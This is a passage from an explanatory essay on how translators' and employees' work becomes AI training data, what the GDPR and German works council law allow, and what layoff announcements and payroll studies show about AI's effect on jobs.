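Many translators work with a translation memory, a program that stores each sentence with its approved translation for reuse. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) explains that this material suits machine learning well because every stored pair gives a system both a question and an expert's answer. The paper describes a cycle in which developers turn translators' work into data, AI learns from it, and the resulting systems compete with translators for work. Translators now also use AI themselves.

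Contracts generally treat a translation as a single finished product. An AI system learns from the pattern of choices across millions of sentences, which the contracts don't mention. A translator who filled a translation memory twenty years ago could hardly have foreseen today's language models, let alone refused to train them or asked for a higher fee.

The paper also describes a possible advantage for translators. Models can deteriorate when developers train them on too much text from other models, and good human translations then become more valuable. Whether translators can charge for this added value depends on who holds the rights to their work and whether developers can tell a human translation from a corrected machine one.

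Translation shows the whole cycle across a profession, but not that any one translator's corrections led to that translator losing work. To show that link within a single firm, researchers would need the log of corrections, proof that the firm trained a system on them, and a record of what happened afterwards to the workers who made them. Few firms would volunteer all three, and Meta has not made clear whether it trained a system on its corrections.

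### What European law restricts

Meta recorded only employees in the United States. Platformer attributes this to European privacy law and worker protections, which it says prevent such invasive tracking. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, doesn't forbid employers to train AI on records of work, but it sets conditions that a programme like Meta's would struggle to meet.

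Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis for collecting personal data, must specify the purpose and may collect only what that purpose requires. An employer would struggle to argue that teaching an agent to use dropdown menus requires every keystroke an employee types into Gmail. Consent is a weak legal basis at work because employees who fear for their jobs are not free to refuse. An employer can rely on its legitimate interests instead, but employees can then object, and the employer must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Article 88 also allows countries to make more specific rules for employment, including monitoring at work.

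Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer whose employees have elected a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. A works council can therefore hold back everybody's records at once, which no individual at Meta could do. The law doesn't automatically give the council a share of the value of an AI trained on those records, but the council can ask for job guarantees or other terms in exchange for its agreement.

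These rules protect people better than they protect expertise. The GDPR covers information about identifiable individuals, so it no longer applies once an employer has truly anonymised the data. A model would learn just as much from the lawyer's corrected clause without her name on it. She also could not easily claim the clause as her property because, as Ekelhart and colleagues point out, a worker's contribution is hard to separate from her employer's data and obligations to clients.

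### What employment figures can add

The cases involve particular firms and can't show how many jobs are at stake. *The Capability Transfer* cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted 116,175 announced job cuts that US employers blamed on AI between January and July 2026. AI was the leading stated reason for five months in a row. But total announced cuts were 41% lower than in 2025, and announced hiring was 37% higher. Employers choose which reason to give, and one that blames AI may have automated the jobs or may be cutting staff to pay for data centres.

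Payroll records don't depend on stated reasons. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, uses records from ADP, a large US payroll company, to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. The first version, from August 2025, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. The November 2025 version put the relative fall at 16%. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall in a similar way. One would expect this pattern if AI were taking over the work that juniors do, as in the Missing Junior Loop.

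Critics point out that interest rates rose and the technology industry's hiring boom ended at about the time ChatGPT appeared, so young programmers would have had a hard time anyway. This can't easily explain the whole result, because the comparison allows for events that affect a whole firm, and the result held when the economists left out technology companies. A Yale Budget Lab study in October 2025 found no clear sign that AI had disrupted the US labour market as a whole. The two findings are compatible, since workers in their early twenties in a few occupations are too few to change the national figures much.

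Neither the announced cuts nor the payroll records show that supplying expertise caused anyone to lose a job. They don't identify whose work trained the systems, and an occupation can be highly exposed because models learned it from public websites. Comparing firms that record their workers with firms that don't might not show whether it did either, because a support assistant trained on one company's best agents can be sold to other companies. The agents whose conversations trained it might keep their jobs while agents elsewhere, who contributed none, lose theirs.
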